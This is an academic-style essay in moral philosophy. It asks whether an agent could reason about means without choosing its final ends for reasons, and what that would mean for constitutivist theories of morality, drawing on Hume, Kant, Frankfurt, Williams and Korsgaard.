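# Purely instrumental agents and moral constitutivism: can an agent reason about means without choosing its final ends for reasons?

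## What a purely instrumental agent is, and why it matters to moral theory

A purely instrumental agent can work out how to achieve its ends but cannot adopt, keep or give up an ultimate end because of reasons for or against it. Philosophers disagree about whether such an agent is possible and, if it is, which norms apply to it. The dispute goes back to David Hume and Immanuel Kant and belongs to the theory of practical reason, which studies reasoning about what to do. It matters to ethics because one family of theories, constitutivism, tries to derive moral norms from the nature of agency. If something could be an agent and reason well about means without being able to choose its ultimate ends for reasons, then being an agent may not be enough to make something subject to moral norms.

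### Ends, reasons and means

An end is whatever an agent is trying to bring about or do. Most ends serve further ends. For example, a man saves money to buy a ticket, and buys the ticket to see his sister. A final end is one the agent pursues for its own sake, not to achieve a further end.

An agent might have only one final end, such as owning a complete set of the stamps a certain country issued before 1900. This stamp collector follows the auctions, learns to spot forgeries, saves, borrows, and changes its plan when a dealer raises the price. But it cannot ask whether the set is worth having. The example is the same whether the collector is a strange human being or something else.

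Philosophers use "means" broadly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) uses the word for anything that may help to bring about an end, and the collector can use means of every kind. Selling the furniture causes it to have money for a purchase. Mounting the last stamp is part of completing the set. Registering as a bidder meets a precondition, keeping the album dry prevents a loss, and bidding on an unsorted box only raises the chance of a find.

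A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an action or of having an end. Agents deciding what to do weigh what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* calls "the considerations that speak for and against" their options. Such reasons differ from causes. Suppose the collector wants the set because an uncle once left the collector an album. The album explains the desire but doesn't show that the set is worth wanting.

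The instrumental principle requires an agent to take the necessary means to her ends or else give up the ends. *Rationality, instrumental* (Way 2012) gives the example of someone who decides to stop smoking and then does nothing towards it, which is irrational. The fault must lie in the will, not in a false belief. *Constitutive Arguments* (Tubert 2010) illustrates this with Thomas Nagel's example of a person who wants a drink and puts a dime in a pencil sharpener. If she believes that pencil sharpeners dispense drinks, her action fits her belief, and any irrationality lies in how she came to believe it. She breaks the instrumental principle only if she knows that no drink will come and still puts the dime in to get one.

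The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on instrumental rationality sets out a stricter formulation, on which an agent is incoherent if it intends an end, believes that it will achieve the end only if it now intends a certain means, and does not intend that means. A dentist who intends to pull a tooth must therefore intend to use her instruments, but she need not intend the pain she knows she will cause, since the tooth will come out whether or not she intends the pain. The word "now" matters because a first-year doctoral student will one day have to submit the final paperwork but need not intend to do so today. Joseph Raz concludes that real occasions for this kind of incoherence may be rare.

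The principle concerns only the fit between an end and the steps towards it. The same entry describes a madman whose strongest desire is to start a nuclear war and who knows that pressing a certain button will do it. If he intends to start the war and intends to press the button, his attitudes cohere. Theories disagree about whether he ought to press it. A desire-based theory, on which an agent ought to do what best satisfies its strongest desires, implies that he ought to. A value-based theory, on which the ends an agent ought to pursue depend on what is valuable independently of its desires, presumably implies that he ought not to. Both theories can accept that a reason to pursue an end is also a reason to take the means to it, but they disagree about where reasons to pursue final ends come from.

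### Four clauses

With these terms in place, an agent is purely instrumental if

1. it has one or more final ends;
2. it forms beliefs about what would be a means to them;
3. it takes means because of those beliefs, and can correct its plans when they go wrong;
4. it cannot adopt, keep or drop a final end because of reasons for or against that end.

The second and third clauses exclude the thermostat. It keeps a room at twenty degrees, which we might loosely call its end, but it has no beliefs about how rooms get warm. If the boiler breaks down, the thermostat keeps closing the same circuit, whereas an agent that wanted a warm room would try something else, such as calling a plumber. The stamp collector, by contrast, reasons well about means.

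The fourth clause excludes a much more familiar kind of agent. Suppose a retired teacher has spent her evenings on stamps for forty years. A friend asks her whether the hobby has been worth so much of her life. She thinks it over, grants that she might have learned the piano, and finds no reason to stop. Her evenings may look exactly like the collector's, but she can assess her end, and she could have stopped because of a good objection. The clause is about a capacity, so a long record of unchanging ends is weak evidence that an agent lacks it.

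The clause also doesn't require the collector's ends to stay fixed. A fever or a blow to the head might rid it of its interest in stamps, and something else might replace them, but this change would have a cause without being made for a reason. A purely instrumental agent can also have several final ends and drop one when it cannot achieve them all. It differs most clearly from an ordinary person when the means are terrible. In an example from the literature on how reasons pass from ends to means, a college can improve its policy only if someone kills the old don who blocks every change. One natural response is that this fact is itself a strong reason against improving the policy, and a decent reformer drops the plan. Suppose that the owner of the last stamp will never part with it alive. The collector can count the risk of prison against killing the owner, because prison would keep it from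 the auctions, but it cannot treat the wrongness of murder as a reason to do without the set.

How sharp the line is depends on what counts as an end. *Instrumentalism* (Fehige 2001) develops a view on which a person desires something, roughly, if she would be pleased when she pictured it fully and vividly, calmly and with a clear mind. Suppose the collector pictures the finished album in this way and feels nothing. If an end is whatever an agent is trying to bring about, the collector seems to have found a reason to stop. If an end is what the agent desires in Fehige's sense, the collector has only learned that the album was never one of its ends. A purely instrumental agent could learn this, because it can discover what it cares about without judging whether that is worth caring about. Some apparent cases of reasoning about final ends may be only discoveries of this kind, and anyone who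 claims that humans do more has to show what else they do.

### A claim about norms and a claim about creatures

The claim that a purely instrumental agent is possible differs from instrumentalism, which Fehige states as the doctrine that our choice of means can be more or less rational while our ends cannot. Instrumentalism is about which norms exist, whereas the possibility claim is about which creatures could exist. A person can therefore accept that such an agent is possible and still reject instrumentalism. On that view, there are good reasons not to give one's whole life to stamps, but the collector fails to see them, as a colour-blind man fails to see a real difference in colour.

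The connection is closer in the other direction. If instrumentalism is true, there are no reasons for or against a final end as such, so nobody ever drops one because of such a reason, and everyone trivially satisfies the fourth clause. Human beings would still differ from the collector, because they *take* things to count for and against their final ends and change their lives accordingly, even if an instrumentalist thinks they are mistaken to do so. The clause therefore picks out an interesting kind of agent only if it also excludes this capacity, which the collector lacks.

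Instrumentalism, the view that practical rationality consists only in taking suitable means to one's ends, raises a well-known problem for ethics. If it is true, an agent who refuses to act morally when acting morally would not serve their ends need not be irrational, as both Way and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry point out. The purely instrumental agent raises a different problem for constitutivism, and this problem remains even if instrumentalism is false.

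### Constitutivism and the house

Christine Korsgaard, who holds the best-known version of constitutivism, explains its central idea with the example of a house. A house is for giving shelter, so it needs walls and a roof, and a leak is a fault in it whether or not its owner minds. A builder who asks why a house should keep out the rain doesn't understand what a house is. Giving shelter is a constitutive standard for houses, meaning one that applies to them because of the kind of thing they are. *Forms of Rational Agency* (Lavin 2017) contrasts the breed standards of a dog show, which people impose on dogs from outside, with the standards of health that a vet applies.

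Constitutivists about morality hold that certain standards come with being an agent, and on the ambitious version these include moral norms. As Luca Ferrero explains in the International Encyclopedia of Ethics (2020), the view is attractive because norms would then rest on something more basic and less disputed, an account of what agents are. Constitutivists would not need the moral realist's normative facts, which hold independently of our nature as agents or reasoners.

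Moral constitutivism has the ambitious aim of showing that morality's authority is both categorical and robust. That authority is categorical if it does not depend on what a particular agent happens to want, and robust, in Ferrero's sense, if it puts actual pressure on agents to comply. A standard of success does not create that pressure by itself. For example, the nature of knives determines which knives are good, but nobody has to preserve a good knife, and there may be excellent reason to destroy one that somebody is about to use as a weapon.

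Agency is usually compared to a game such as chess, where a person who moves a rook diagonally is no longer playing. The comparison leaves the constitutivist with two problems. Stating the rules of chess already says what chess is, but saying what an agent is does not state the moral law, so the constitutivist has to derive it. The rules of chess also matter only to someone with a reason to play. Tubert makes this second point with soccer and then with Philippa Foot's example of etiquette. The rules of etiquette apply to a guest whether or not he cares about them, but it does not follow that a guest who does not care has any reason to obey. Korsgaard answers that agency, unlike chess, is not optional, because we cannot help acting, which she calls our "plight".

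That answer raises a further worry, which Ferrero calls the problem of the thin basis. The less we build into the notion of an agent, the more plausible it is that none of us can escape being one, but the harder it is to derive any moral content from the notion. A richer notion makes this easier, but then one may ask why anybody should be an agent of that richer sort. The purely instrumental agent is a concrete case of the problem because it is about as thin as an agent can be while still reasoning about what to do.

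### The argument from possibility

The argument against the ambitious constitutivist has three premises:

1. If moral norms hold because of what it is to be an agent, they hold for every possible agent.
2. Moral norms hold only for agents that can choose their final ends for reasons.
3. There could be an agent without that capacity, such as the stamp collector.

The second and third premises imply that there could be an agent for which moral norms do not hold. Given the first premise, it follows that the nature of agency does not explain why moral norms hold.

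The argument is valid, and its conclusion follows if a purely instrumental agent is even possible. The second premise may seem to concede too much to the critic, but Kantian constitutivists have their own grounds for accepting it. In Ferrero's summary of Korsgaard, a rational agent has some distance from its incentives and must choose the principles that determine which of them give it reasons. Those principles must be acceptable to all other rational agents, and this requirement leads to morality. The derivation starts from a choice that the stamp collector never makes, because stamps motivate it and it cannot step back and ask whether they should.

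The third premise is a stronger claim than it seems, because a constitutive standard also applies to things that fall short of it. A house that has lost its roof in a storm is still a house, but a poor one because it lets in the rain. Similarly, a constitutivist can allow that an injury might remove a human agent's capacity to assess its ends, and say that the standards of agency still apply to the damaged agent. The critic therefore has to show that the collector is a complete agent of its kind, lacking nothing that an agent as such should have, and a description of its behavior will hardly show that.

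Another question is whether the example is more than a play on words. Tubert imagines an agent*, a being like an agent in every way except that it does not care about moral requirements, and asks why anyone should mind being an agent* rather than an agent. David Enoch has pressed much the same question since 2006 about beings he calls "shmagents". If the constitutivist replies only by withholding the word "agent", her point is only about labels. Tubert thinks she does better to show that moral requirements follow from a feature so central that nothing recognisably like agency would remain without it. The stamp collector tests that proposal. It lacks the general capacity to choose final ends for reasons, and its indifference to morality is one consequence among many, whereas an agent* lacks only moral concern. The stamp collector still has ends, forms beliefs, plans and learns from its failures.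 That will look like agency to most people, so the constitutivist needs to explain why it is not.

Constitutivists have three replies.

**A purely instrumental agent is impossible.** On this view the third premise is false, because the description of the collector is incoherent given what reasoning about means involves. Korsgaard (1997), in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, argues that there can be no requirement to take means unless there are also norms for adopting ends. O'Connell (2023), in *Against the Possibility of a Merely Instrumentally Rational Agent*, argues for the impossibility from the special way instrumental reasoning uses concepts. A successful argument of this kind would remove the counterexample but would not establish moral constitutivism, because an agent might have to assess its final ends and do so by standards that have nothing to do with morality, as a connoisseur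 or a fanatic does.

**Moral norms bind only agents of a richer kind.** Here the constitutivist accepts the conclusion and gives up the claim about agency as such. On this view, there are several kinds of agency, each with its own constitutive standards, and morality belongs to ours. Lavin explores an approach of this sort, which rejects the assumption that all agents share one form of agency. Morality's authority would rest on facts that could have been otherwise, but, as Ferrero notes, it could still be categorical for us, provided that no other form of agency is open to us. The reply also implies that the collector violates no norm of its own agency by ignoring morality, even if its conduct can be criticized on other grounds.

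**Morality follows even from instrumental agency.** A constitutivist who takes this line rejects the second premise. She grants that the collector is possible but denies that it escapes morality. Ferrero calls such views Humean because they start from the less demanding picture of a rational agent as merely instrumental, and he counts Sharon Street and Michael Smith among their proponents. Smith expects to derive morality from this starting point, though not all the proponents do. *A constitutivist theory of reasons* (Smith 2013) promises an argument that anyone who was able to respond rationally to the situation, and used that ability, would choose to act morally. This is the boldest of the replies, and it starts from the least. It has to show why other people's claims should matter to an agent that has only an interest in stamps, some beliefs about where to find them, and a readiness to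 act on those beliefs.

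## From Hume to the 1990s: early pictures of an agent that does not choose its ends

Philosophers described agents of this kind long before anyone used them to argue against constitutivism. Hume gave the first influential description, and he thought it fitted human beings.

### Reason and passion in Hume's *Treatise*

In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume attacks the common idea that people are virtuous to the extent that their reason masters their passions. He claims that reason alone never moves the will, and that it cannot oppose a passion.

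Hume's first argument divides reasoning into demonstration, which deals with relations between ideas, as in mathematics, and probable reasoning, which deals with matters of fact, especially causes and effects. Neither, he argues, moves anyone by itself. A merchant adds up his accounts with someone to learn what sum will pay the debt, so the arithmetic affects what he does only by informing him about causes and effects. Knowing that one thing causes another matters only to someone who already cares about one of them. The prospect of pleasure or pain produces desire or aversion, and the feeling then spreads to whatever reasoning shows to be a cause or effect of its object. Reason also cannot stop an impulse, because only a contrary impulse could do that, and reason cannot produce one. Hume concludes that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

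Hume's second argument is about representation. A belief can be false because it is a copy of something and may not match it. Hume thinks a passion is not a copy of anything. A man's anger no more refers to some other object than his thirst or his height does. A passion therefore cannot be true or false, so it cannot contradict reason. People do call passions unreasonable, and Hume accepts this in two cases: when a passion rests on belief in something that doesn't exist, and when someone chooses means that won't work because they have misjudged causes and effects. In both cases the fault strictly lies in the judgment. If there is no false judgment, it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratch on one's finger, or to choose one's own ruin to spare a stranger a slight unease.

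Hume's theory can also explain the retired teacher, who seemed to do something the collector could not when she asked whether her hobby had been worth forty years. Hume observes that some passions, such as love of life, kindness to children and a general appetite for good, are calm. They cause little disturbance in the mind, so people mistake them for reason. On this account, when the teacher reflects, her attachment to stamps competes with some calmer passion. If Hume is right, human beings are also purely instrumental agents, but with more passions than the collector has, including calmer ones.

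### Does reason require anyone to take the means?

"Humean" is now a common name for instrumentalism. Piper (1986), in *Instrumentalism, Objectivity, and Moral Justification*, describes this modern tradition's conception of the self. On this view, desires motivate the self, and it is rationally coherent to the extent that it plans to satisfy as many of them as it can, as efficiently as it can. Such an agent falls short of a standard of reason if it neglects the means to satisfying its desires.

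Readers disagree about whether Hume's own agent is subject to any standard of instrumental rationality. Millgram (1995), in *Was Hume a Humean?*, argues that it is not. He points out that Hume's arguments are valid only if their conclusion is that reasoning never settles practical questions, whether about ends or about means. Suppose someone wants a persimmon, works out that there is one on top of the refrigerator, has no competing desire, and still forms no desire to fetch it. An instrumentalist would call this irrational. On Millgram's reading of Hume, the person has made no mistake, because her beliefs are true and the absence of a desire is not an error. Reasoning supplies beliefs about means, and human desires usually follow them, but on this reading that is a fact about human psychology and not a requirement of reason.

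Hume's two cases of unreasonable passion support this reading. The second case covers a woman who puts a dime in a pencil sharpener because she believes it dispenses drinks. It does not cover a woman who wants a drink and puts in the dime knowing that none will come. She has made no false judgment, yet she is the one who breaks the instrumental principle.

Millgram explains this strange view by Hume's theory of mental content. For Hume, ideas are like pictures and represent things by resembling them. Everything else in a picture is part of what it depicts, so only its brightness, which Hume calls vivacity, can make it a belief rather than a mere fancy. Vivacity varies along one dimension, and desire has no place on it, because making a belief more vivid does not turn it into a desire. Desires therefore cannot be pictures, and reasoning, which works on pictures, cannot produce or correct them.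 Millgram concludes that instrumentalists cannot borrow Hume's arguments, because nobody now accepts the theory of content behind them. He adds that Hume withdrew the claim about vivacity in the appendix to the *Treatise*, and that an argument in the later *Enquiry* looks distinctly instrumentalist.

Finlay (2009), in *Against All Reason?*, similarly holds that the only genuine practical reason in Hume is theoretical reason serving desire. Kong (2013), in *Hume and practical reason*, argues against sceptical readers, including Jean Hampton and Korsgaard, that Hume could not justify his own account of political justice if he had no account of practical reason. Nicholas Sturgeon, whom Millgram quotes, finds three models of practical reasoning in the *Treatise* and finds it hard to believe that Hume took the sceptical one seriously. Millgram's reconstruction of the two arguments fits the text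 better than the alternatives do, at least for this section of the book, though Sturgeon's doubt is understandable.

Hume's agent meets the four clauses on either reading, but the readings differ over lapses. Suppose the collector wants the last stamp, knows that it comes up for sale this afternoon, has nothing else to do, and stays at home. The instrumentalist says the collector is irrational. The sceptic says its desire has failed to spread in the usual way, much as a match sometimes fails to light. A creature that always lapsed like this would not be purely instrumental, because it would never take the means and so would fail the third clause.

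Kant holds that reason requires people to take the means to their ends, and he tries to explain why. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he calls a command of reason hypothetical if it requires an action as a means to something the agent wills, and categorical if it holds whatever else the agent wills. Hypothetical imperatives of skill do not depend on whether the end is good. Kant says that the instructions a doctor needs to cure a man and those a poisoner needs to kill him are of equal value, since each set serves its purpose perfectly.

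Kant derives the requirement from the idea of willing. Willing an end is more than wishing for it, because someone who wills an effect thinks of himself as its cause, and therefore as using the means needed to produce it. So whoever wills the end also wills the indispensable means in his power, so far as reason has decisive influence on his actions. Kant calls this proposition analytic, meaning that the concept of willing an end already contains it. For example, a person needs geometry to learn that drawing intersecting arcs is the only sure method of bisecting a line. Once he knows this, he needs no further discovery to see that if he fully wills to bisect the line, he also wills to draw the arcs.

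Without the words about reason's influence, Kant's claim would imply that nobody could will an end and fail to will the means, and a requirement that nobody can break does not guide anyone. Those words make the claim a description of a fully rational will, and a person who has decided to stop smoking but does nothing about it falls short of that description. Philosophers still dispute where the requirement gets its authority and whether it applies to an end that its holder has no reason to pursue.

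Kant did not settle whether an agent could have only this much practical reason. In a footnote to *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (1793), he imagines a supremely rational being that calculates the greatest sum of what it is inclined towards, and the means of getting it, without even suspecting that there is a moral law. This being resembles the stamp collector, although Kant does not say that it is unable to choose among its inclinations for reasons. In the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), however, he holds that having any end is an act of freedom, because nobody has an end without making something his end. If this is true of every being with ends, the collector has no ends and is merely attracted to stamps.

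### An agent that does not care which desire moves it

The best-known modern relative of the collector is the wanton, which Harry Frankfurt (1971) introduces in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* to show what makes someone a person. Many creatures have first-order desires, which are desires to do one thing or another. People also have second-order desires, which are desires to have or not to have some desire. For example, a doctor who treats addicts might want to feel a craving for the drug in order to understand his patients, without wanting to take it. Frankfurt calls a second-order desire a second-order volition when it is a desire that a particular first-order desire be the one that moves one to act. The doctor's desire is not a volition, because he doesn't want to act on the craving. Persons have second-order volitions. A wanton has first-order desires but no second-order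 volitions, and Frankfurt counts as wantons all very young children, all non-human animals that have desires, and perhaps some adults.

Frankfurt illustrates the difference with two addicts who have the same physiological condition and always give in. The first hates his addiction. He wants both to take the drug and to abstain, and he wants to act on the desire to abstain, so when he takes the drug he can say that a force not his own has moved him. The wanton addict may have the same conflicting desires and be partly dissatisfied whichever prevails, but he has no preference about which one does. He may have to deliberate about how to get the drug, and Frankfurt says that a wanton may have "rational faculties of a high order", but he never considers whether his desires are worth having.

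A clever wanton clearly meets the first three clauses, though an infant probably does not. The fourth is harder, because a wanton might not care which desire moves him and still be able to choose final ends for reasons. Frankfurt allows that a wanton's unconcern may come from a lack of the capacity for reflection or from "mindless indifference" to evaluating his desires. The fourth clause is about capacity, so a wanton who could assess his ends but is indifferent to doing so is not a purely instrumental agent.

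An agent can also be purely instrumental without being a wanton. Suppose the collector gets sleepy at evening auctions and misses a bid whenever it naps, so it wants to be moved by its desire for stamps rather than its desire for rest. It cares which desire wins and so has a second-order volition, but it still cannot ask whether the set is worth having. Frankfurt's account allows this, since he says that people may form second-order volitions capriciously and on any basis whatever. Gary Watson objected in 1975 that people who deliberate usually ask which course of action is most worth taking, and only rarely which of their desires they want to prevail. The fourth clause is closer to Watson's question than to Frankfurt's.

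Frankfurt says that nothing in the concept of a wanton implies that it cannot reason or deliberate about how to do what it wants. That is true of his definition, but he doesn't argue that a rational wanton is possible, and his claim will not persuade a philosopher who thinks that deliberating about means already involves some judgment of ends. The essay does give a clear picture of intelligence without self-assessment, which many readers find coherent.

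### How much deliberation is about means?

What the collector lacks depends on how much reasoning counts as reasoning about means. Bernard Williams (1979), in *Internal and External Reasons*, begins with a simple model on which a person has a reason to do something if doing it will serve one of his desires. He calls the model "sub-Humean", since Hume's own views are more complex, and sets out to improve it. In the improved version, a person's reasons depend on a "subjective motivational set", which contains loyalties, projects, patterns of emotional reaction and dispositions to evaluate things in certain ways, as well as desires. An internal reason is one that the person could reach from this set by sound deliberation. An external reason would hold even if the person could not reach it this way, and Williams doubts that there are any.

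The account needs a broad notion of deliberation, and Williams supplies one. For him, deliberation includes looking for the most convenient or pleasant way to get what one wants, ordering projects so that they all fit, and considering which of two conflicting aims matters more. It also includes making vague ends specific, as when friends who want an entertaining evening decide what would count as one. People also use their imagination when they deliberate, and someone who vividly pictures a thing he wanted may stop wanting it or find a new desire.

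The collector could do much of this. It could find the cheapest route to an auction and schedule its purchases. If it had several final ends, it could act on its strongest desire, but it could not judge that one desire deserved priority. This limit is easier to see when an end is vague. Suppose the collector has to decide whether a complete set includes misprinted stamps. It could find out how dealers use the word "complete", or choose the album that attracts it more, but it could not ask which album would be better to have. *Rational Deliberation of Ends* (1986), a Harvard dissertation, argues that people can rationally establish, specify and reconcile their ends, even those they value solely for their own sake. If that is correct, making an end specific can involve more than discovering what one already wanted, and the collector can do only part of it.

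Imagination is a less clear case. If picturing the finished album ends the collector's desire, the collector has dropped the end for a reason only if it took something in the picture to count against the end. Williams can leave this open, because his thesis concerns which reasons people have. He shows that human deliberation goes well beyond finding causes, but his argument doesn't exclude an agent limited to the simpler kinds of deliberation. For such an agent, his thesis has an uncomfortable consequence. If the collector's motivational set contains only a desire for stamps, and killing the owner of the last stamp would not put the collection at risk, the collector has no reason to spare him. Williams accepted such results, and pointed out that one can call a man brutal without claiming that he has a reason to behave better.

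Aurel Kolnai had already made a more direct attack in *Deliberation Is of Ends* (1962). His title reverses Aristotle's remark that we do not deliberate about ends. Aristotle's example is a doctor, who does not deliberate about whether to heal. Millgram notes that Kolnai treated Aristotle as the spokesman for instrumentalism. Many scholars now think that Aristotle allowed deliberation about how to specify an end, but Cammack, in *Aristotle's Denial of Deliberation about Ends*, takes him at his word. She argues that, for Aristotle, deliberation covers only practical matters in our power, and our ends are not in our power because they come from nature. Even on this reading, people can reflect on their ends in other ways, so Aristotle's doctor is not a purely instrumental agent.

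*The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* attributes to Kolnai and Williams the view that all genuinely practical reasoning is about ends and that reasoning about means is really theoretical. An example makes this plausible. A stamp collector, a rival bidder and a railway clerk with no interest in stamps all know the same thing when they know that the night train reaches the auction by nine. What to do becomes a practical question for the collector when the ticket costs money he could spend on something else, because he then has to ask whether the auction is worth it.

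Kolnai thus agrees with Millgram's Hume that finding means is theoretical work. Millgram's Hume concludes that there is no practical reasoning, while Kolnai concludes that practical reasoning must be about ends. Neither conclusion makes the collector impossible, because the second and third clauses require only that it have beliefs about means and act on them. Since the collector has only one final end, it judges the price of the ticket by whether the trip or the money would do more for the collection. If Kolnai is right, though, the collector never engages in practical reasoning, so nobody can cite it as an example of practical reason that works without judging ends. His claim is about what counts as deliberation. It supports the view that humans do more than the collector, because humans plainly ask whether an end is worth what they must give up for it.

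### Wanting without seeing anything good

Warren Quinn's *Putting Rationality in Its Place* (1993) argues against the idea that wanting something is enough to make it rational to pursue it. Quinn imagines a man who is disposed to turn on any radio he sees that is off. He doesn't do this to hear anything or for any other purpose, and he sees nothing good in a radio's being on. Quinn finds it incredible that this state gives the man even a weak reason to turn on a radio, and infers that a desire makes an action reasonable only if it involves seeing something good in the action or its object. Reasoning about means would then depend on judging what is good.

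Humeans have replied that the man, as Quinn describes him, has no desire. If he took pleasure in the thought of every radio playing, he would have a desire and a slight reason to act on it. Without that pleasure he has only a pathological urge, and Humeans never said that urges give anyone reasons. Fehige's account, on which a person desires what would please her if she pictured it fully and calmly, gives much the same result. I don't think this reply defends every desire-based theory, because many of them treat a desire as nothing more than a disposition to bring something about, and so imply that the man has a reason.

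The example shows at most that a purely instrumental agent has no reason to pursue its end if it is attached to that end as the man is to radios. It does not show that there could be no such agent, since the example works only if the man himself is possible. That conclusion would require the further premise that nothing counts as an agent unless it sees some good in what it does. The example gives this premise little support, because we can easily imagine the man fetching a ladder to reach a radio on a high shelf, or buying batteries for one that has gone dead.

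The collector need not resemble him anyway, since it might picture the finished album with delight. A follower of Quinn may answer that anyone who delights in the album already sees it as good in some way, so the collector does judge its end. But an agent can delight in something without being able to ask whether that thing deserves delight, and the fourth clause rules out only the ability to ask this. A child who loves a song is in roughly this position.

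### Learning from experience what to want

Instrumentalists often ask what else practical reasoning could be if it does not start from what a person already wants. In the dissertation *Instrumental and Non-Instrumental Practical Reasoning* (1991), Millgram attributes the popularity of their view to the lack of clearly described alternatives and offers three. In the first, people learn what the objects of their desires really are, find them incompatible, and are therefore rationally required to revise what they want. In the second, pleasure is a guide to which things are desirable in themselves. In the third, love and friendship play a part in adjusting a person's ends.

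The first alternative distinguishes people from the collector less than it may seem. When a purely instrumental agent drops one of two ends because it cannot achieve both, it meets a requirement not to pursue incompatible ends, but it does not judge either end less worth pursuing.

Pleasure poses a harder problem. Millgram developed the idea in *Practical Induction* (1997), which Andrei Buckareff describes in a review as defending a legitimate and indispensable form of inference, the practical counterpart of induction about facts. Just as people infer general beliefs from what they have observed, they infer what is worth wanting from their experience of particular things. For example, a woman joins a choir only because she hopes to meet people. To her surprise she loves the rehearsals, has the same experience with a second choir, and concludes that singing with others is worth doing for its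 own sake. She has acquired a new final end, and her enjoyment of both choirs is evidence for it.

An instrumentalist will say that she wanted pleasure all along and has found a new means to it. Hume's remark about fruit suggests the same treatment, since a man who longs for a fruit because he expects it to taste good stops longing for it once he learns that it does not. The instrumentalist takes the pleasure to be the end and singing a way to get it, while Millgram takes the pleasure to be a sign that singing is desirable, as a clear view of a bird is a sign that the bird is there. One way to decide between them is to ask whether she would take a pill that gave her the same pleasure without the singing. If she would refuse it, the instrumentalist has to say that she also has a separate desire to sing, and explain why she was right to form that desire after the rehearsals but would have been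 foolish to form it after a bad one.

If Millgram's description is correct, instrumentalism is false of human beings, and the stamp collector lacks an ability that humans use all the time. Whether every agent needs this ability depends on what "indispensable" means. A creature whose surroundings change, and whose desires may not suit them, will do badly if it cannot learn what is worth wanting. Once the collector completes its album, it will have nothing to do and no way of finding out what else might be worth doing. That is a serious handicap, but until the album is complete, the collector can follow the auctions and bid as well as anyone.

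## 1997: the argument that a norm about means needs norms about ends

Many philosophers who doubt that reason requires anyone to be moral still accept that it requires people to take the means to their ends. In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, Korsgaard argues that this combination is incoherent, because there could be no requirement to take the means to one's ends without norms for which ends to adopt. If she is right, it is hard to see how the instrumental principle could apply to the stamp collector, which cannot respond to norms for ends.

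Korsgaard criticises two older accounts of the instrumental principle. She objects that rationalists cannot explain how it motivates anyone, and that empiricists such as Hume cannot explain how it guides anyone. Her objection to the empiricists leads to the argument about ends, which runs roughly as follows:

1. A principle is a norm for an agent only if the agent can violate it.
2. If an agent's end is simply whatever it most wants at the moment, as shown by what it does, the agent cannot violate the instrumental principle.
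3. So if the instrumental principle is a norm for an agent, having an end must differ from wanting something most at the moment.
4. The difference is that having an end is a commitment. The agent takes the end to be worth pursuing even when it wants something else more.
5. An agent can take an end to be worth pursuing only if there are norms about which ends to pursue.
6. So the instrumental principle is a norm for an agent only if there are also norms for its ends.

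### Mistakes and failures of will

In *The Myth of Egoism*, Korsgaard (1999) explains that a person violates a principle of practical reason only if she fails by her own standards. Someone who mistakes a glass of white vinegar for vodka and adds vermouth and olives does the wrong thing, but only her factual judgment needs correcting.

Some philosophers think that nobody fails in this way about means, because anyone who sees that an action will promote her end will want to do it. Korsgaard replies that this turns "ought" into a prediction. Telling a woman that she ought to see a dentist would mean only that she would want to go if she understood what the visit would do for her. "Ought" would work as it does when we say that a man who left the office an hour ago ought to be home by now. A reliable pattern in human motivation also does not amount to a requirement. Even if people always cried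 and stamped their feet when criticised, reason would not require them to do so.

One of Korsgaard's examples in the 1997 paper, which Finlay also discusses, is a woman who has resolved to overcome her fear of roller coasters but walks away in terror. If her end is whatever she most wants at the moment, her end is now to get away, and walking is a good means to it. We can call her irrational only if riding the roller coaster was still her end as she walked away. Korsgaard thinks Hume cannot say that it was, because she reads him as identifying a person's end with what that person most wants, and as judging what they most want by what they do.

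In a passage that Hubin quotes in *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality* (2001), Korsgaard looks for a way to separate a person's ends from what he actually pursues. One option is that his ends are what he has reason to want, which openly brings in norms for ends. The other is that his ends are what he "really wants", as opposed to what he thinks he wants or wants just now. Korsgaard argues that the second option helps only if he ought to do what he really wants even when he is tempted not to, and she thinks this "ought" also goes beyond the instrumental principle.

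Jean Hampton made a parallel argument in *The Authority of Reason* (1998). As Finlay reports it, she points out that an "ought" that depends on a desire is distinct from that desire. If the "ought" has objective authority, it has the same kind of authority as a categorical imperative, so a naturalist who finds such authority too mysterious for morality should reject it for means too. Hampton also holds that an instrumentally irrational person wants the end she judges best but does not will it, where willing means sustaining a commitment through action. Finlay objects that this changes the subject, since the familiar instrumental principle guides people once they have willed an end, not in deciding which end to will. His objection leaves Hampton's point about authority intact, but that point shows only that objective norms for ends are no stranger than an objective norm for means, not that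 any norms for ends exist objectively.

### The collector at the auction

Suppose the last stamp comes up for sale. The collector is in the room with enough money, and knows that one more bid will win and that no other copy exists. It does not bid, and the stamp goes to someone else.

If the collector misread the lot number, it made the same kind of mistake as in the vinegar example. If it had lost interest in the set, it no longer had the end. It violated the instrumental principle only if it was still trying to complete the set and something else, such as fright at the hush in the room, stopped it from bidding. In Korsgaard's view, such a violation requires the collector to side with the desire for stamps against the fright. But the collector cannot ask whether the set is worth having, so Korsgaard would say that one impulse was simply stronger than the other and that the collector did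 not violate the principle.

Even if this is correct, the collector may still be possible, because a purely instrumental agent, as defined, need not be irrational when it neglects the means to its ends. A follower of Hume as Millgram reads him could accept Korsgaard's conclusion and describe the collector as a creature that usually takes the means to its ends but is not required to.

To rule the collector out, Korsgaard needs the further premise that reasoning about means consists in following a norm, and she does hold something like this. In the 1999 lecture, she observes that a man might believe that P, that Q, and that if P then Q, without noticing any connection between them. His beliefs would conform to logic, but he would not have reasoned. He still would not have reasoned if his beliefs that P and that if P then Q caused his belief that Q without his noticing. To reason, he has to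 put the two premises together according to the rule and so bring himself to the conclusion. She thinks that willing is active in the same way, and that a person who wills an end determines herself to take the means.

This excludes a collector whose hand goes up by reflex. But the collector can also notice that bidding is the way to complete the set, and bid because it has noticed this. It seems to combine its end and its belief much as the logician combines premises, and a logician can draw a conclusion from premises without asking whether they are true. Korsgaard has to show why the collector cannot draw a practical conclusion from an end without asking whether the end is good.

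An agent could also take an end to be worth pursuing without being able to assess it. A collector might regard the complete set as the one thing worth having, as some people regard their family's honour, and be unable to doubt this. Such a collector would have the commitment that Korsgaard describes and still be purely instrumental, because no reason could lead it to give up the set. She might answer that a conviction nobody can question is not a judgment, since a judgment has to be open to correction. That may be right, but it is an additional claim about judgment and does not follow from the requirement that norms be violable.

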